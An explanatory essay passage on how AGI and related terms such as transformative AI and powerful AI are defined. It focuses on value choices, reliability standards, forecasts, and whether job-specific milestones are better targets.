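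Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument about values concerns goals that look purely technical but depend on political, social or ethical choices. Their example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, whose formula contains no explicit values but still favours some abilities over others by giving more weight to simpler environments. They accept that ideas can be contested, and note that disagreement about the meaning of privacy has helped that idea adapt to new circumstances. They object when people present one answer as neutral and so avoid the argument about values.

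Reliability involves the same kind of choice. Suppose a welfare office uses software that decides 99% of claims correctly and wrongly refuses the rest, so the office saves money but a few claimants lose their income. Another program might decide only 98% correctly but make mistakes only by paying people who don't qualify. Whether either program is as good as a human official depends partly on which mistakes matter more, which a success rate doesn't measure.

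Another of the traps, "generality debt", is relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. A hospital that wants software to transcribe doctors' notes can require that the software never change a drug's dose. A company that sets out to build AGI has no particular task on which to base such a requirement, so it can put off deciding which errors are acceptable until hospitals are already using the product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend several specific goals instead of one general one, and want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

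But people can state their value choices without abandoning the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves credit Morris and colleagues with examining the disagreements openly. Specific goals may also not cover what happens when a single system can do thousands of jobs, which is a reason to have a word for generality. If researchers need a unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI, though less likely to be mistaken for a technical standard.

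In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects. Businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work before a new ability makes much economic difference, and they can do this only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A program that could run a bank is much less dangerous if it has no access to the accounts. They therefore think that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act, and that people could recognise a system as transformative only in retrospect.

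The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was an exception, since a verified declaration of AGI would have had immediate effects, but only because the companies had agreed that it should. OpenAI had moved some way towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view before it agreed to the expert panel. In March 2025, The Decoder reports, it wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a discontinuous moment and regarded the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

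Gradual gains in reliability could still change a particular job suddenly, because a small improvement might persuade an expert to stop checking the AI's work. OpenAI's GDPval study estimates that flawless AI work makes an expert 3.6 times faster if she checks all of it, but 90 times faster if she stops checking. An accountant might reach that point years before a surgeon, so these jumps don't give the whole economy a single date for AGI, and it makes more sense to watch for thresholds in each occupation.

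The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that AGI is like the destination of a long drive. London is a clear enough destination for a driver leaving Edinburgh, but she needs an address once she reaches the suburbs. On this view, the term was useful when AI was far from human ability, and the present arguments about it are to be expected now that AI is closer.

Metaculus's forecasts fit Irving's comparison quite well. In 2020 its harder AGI question had a median date about fifty years away, so a three-year difference between definitions would hardly have mattered. By October 2026 the median for the easier question was eleven months away, and the gap between the two questions was over three years. But the comparison works only if the definitions are fairly close together, and AI Impacts' latest survey put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI. The comparison also supports part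 of the critics' case, because it implies that people should stop relying on the broad term once AGI is near.

### Whether other terms settle the question of reliability

"Transformative AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016, refers to AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI needs only enough reliability to cause that change, which might be very little. A system that failed 999 times and then found a cheap source of clean energy could transform the world, even though it would be useless as a bookkeeper. Because the term defines AI by its effects, nobody can say with confidence whether a system is reliable enough to qualify until those effects appear.

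Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work independently for days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. The comparison with an employee implies that the system should be dependable and should notice when it doesn't understand. But employees vary, and Amodei doesn't say how often the system may fail. His definition requires more ability than most definitions of AGI but is about as unclear on reliability.

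Milestones for particular jobs are better at specifying how reliable a system must be. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone sets a standard for AI research, at least in principle, because a company would consider the system's mistakes before preferring it to human researchers. But outsiders may never learn what the company would choose, and the milestone doesn't set a standard for the same system working as a nurse or a judge.

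A milestone can also include a success rate, such as completing 99% of month-long software projects without help. Researchers could test a system against this milestone, but they would need hundreds of attempts. They would also have to choose the projects and decide whether one with a hidden security flaw counts as complete. A 90% success rate might satisfy a customer who can restore yesterday's version after a failure, but 99% would be far too low for a customer whose software controls a dialysis machine.
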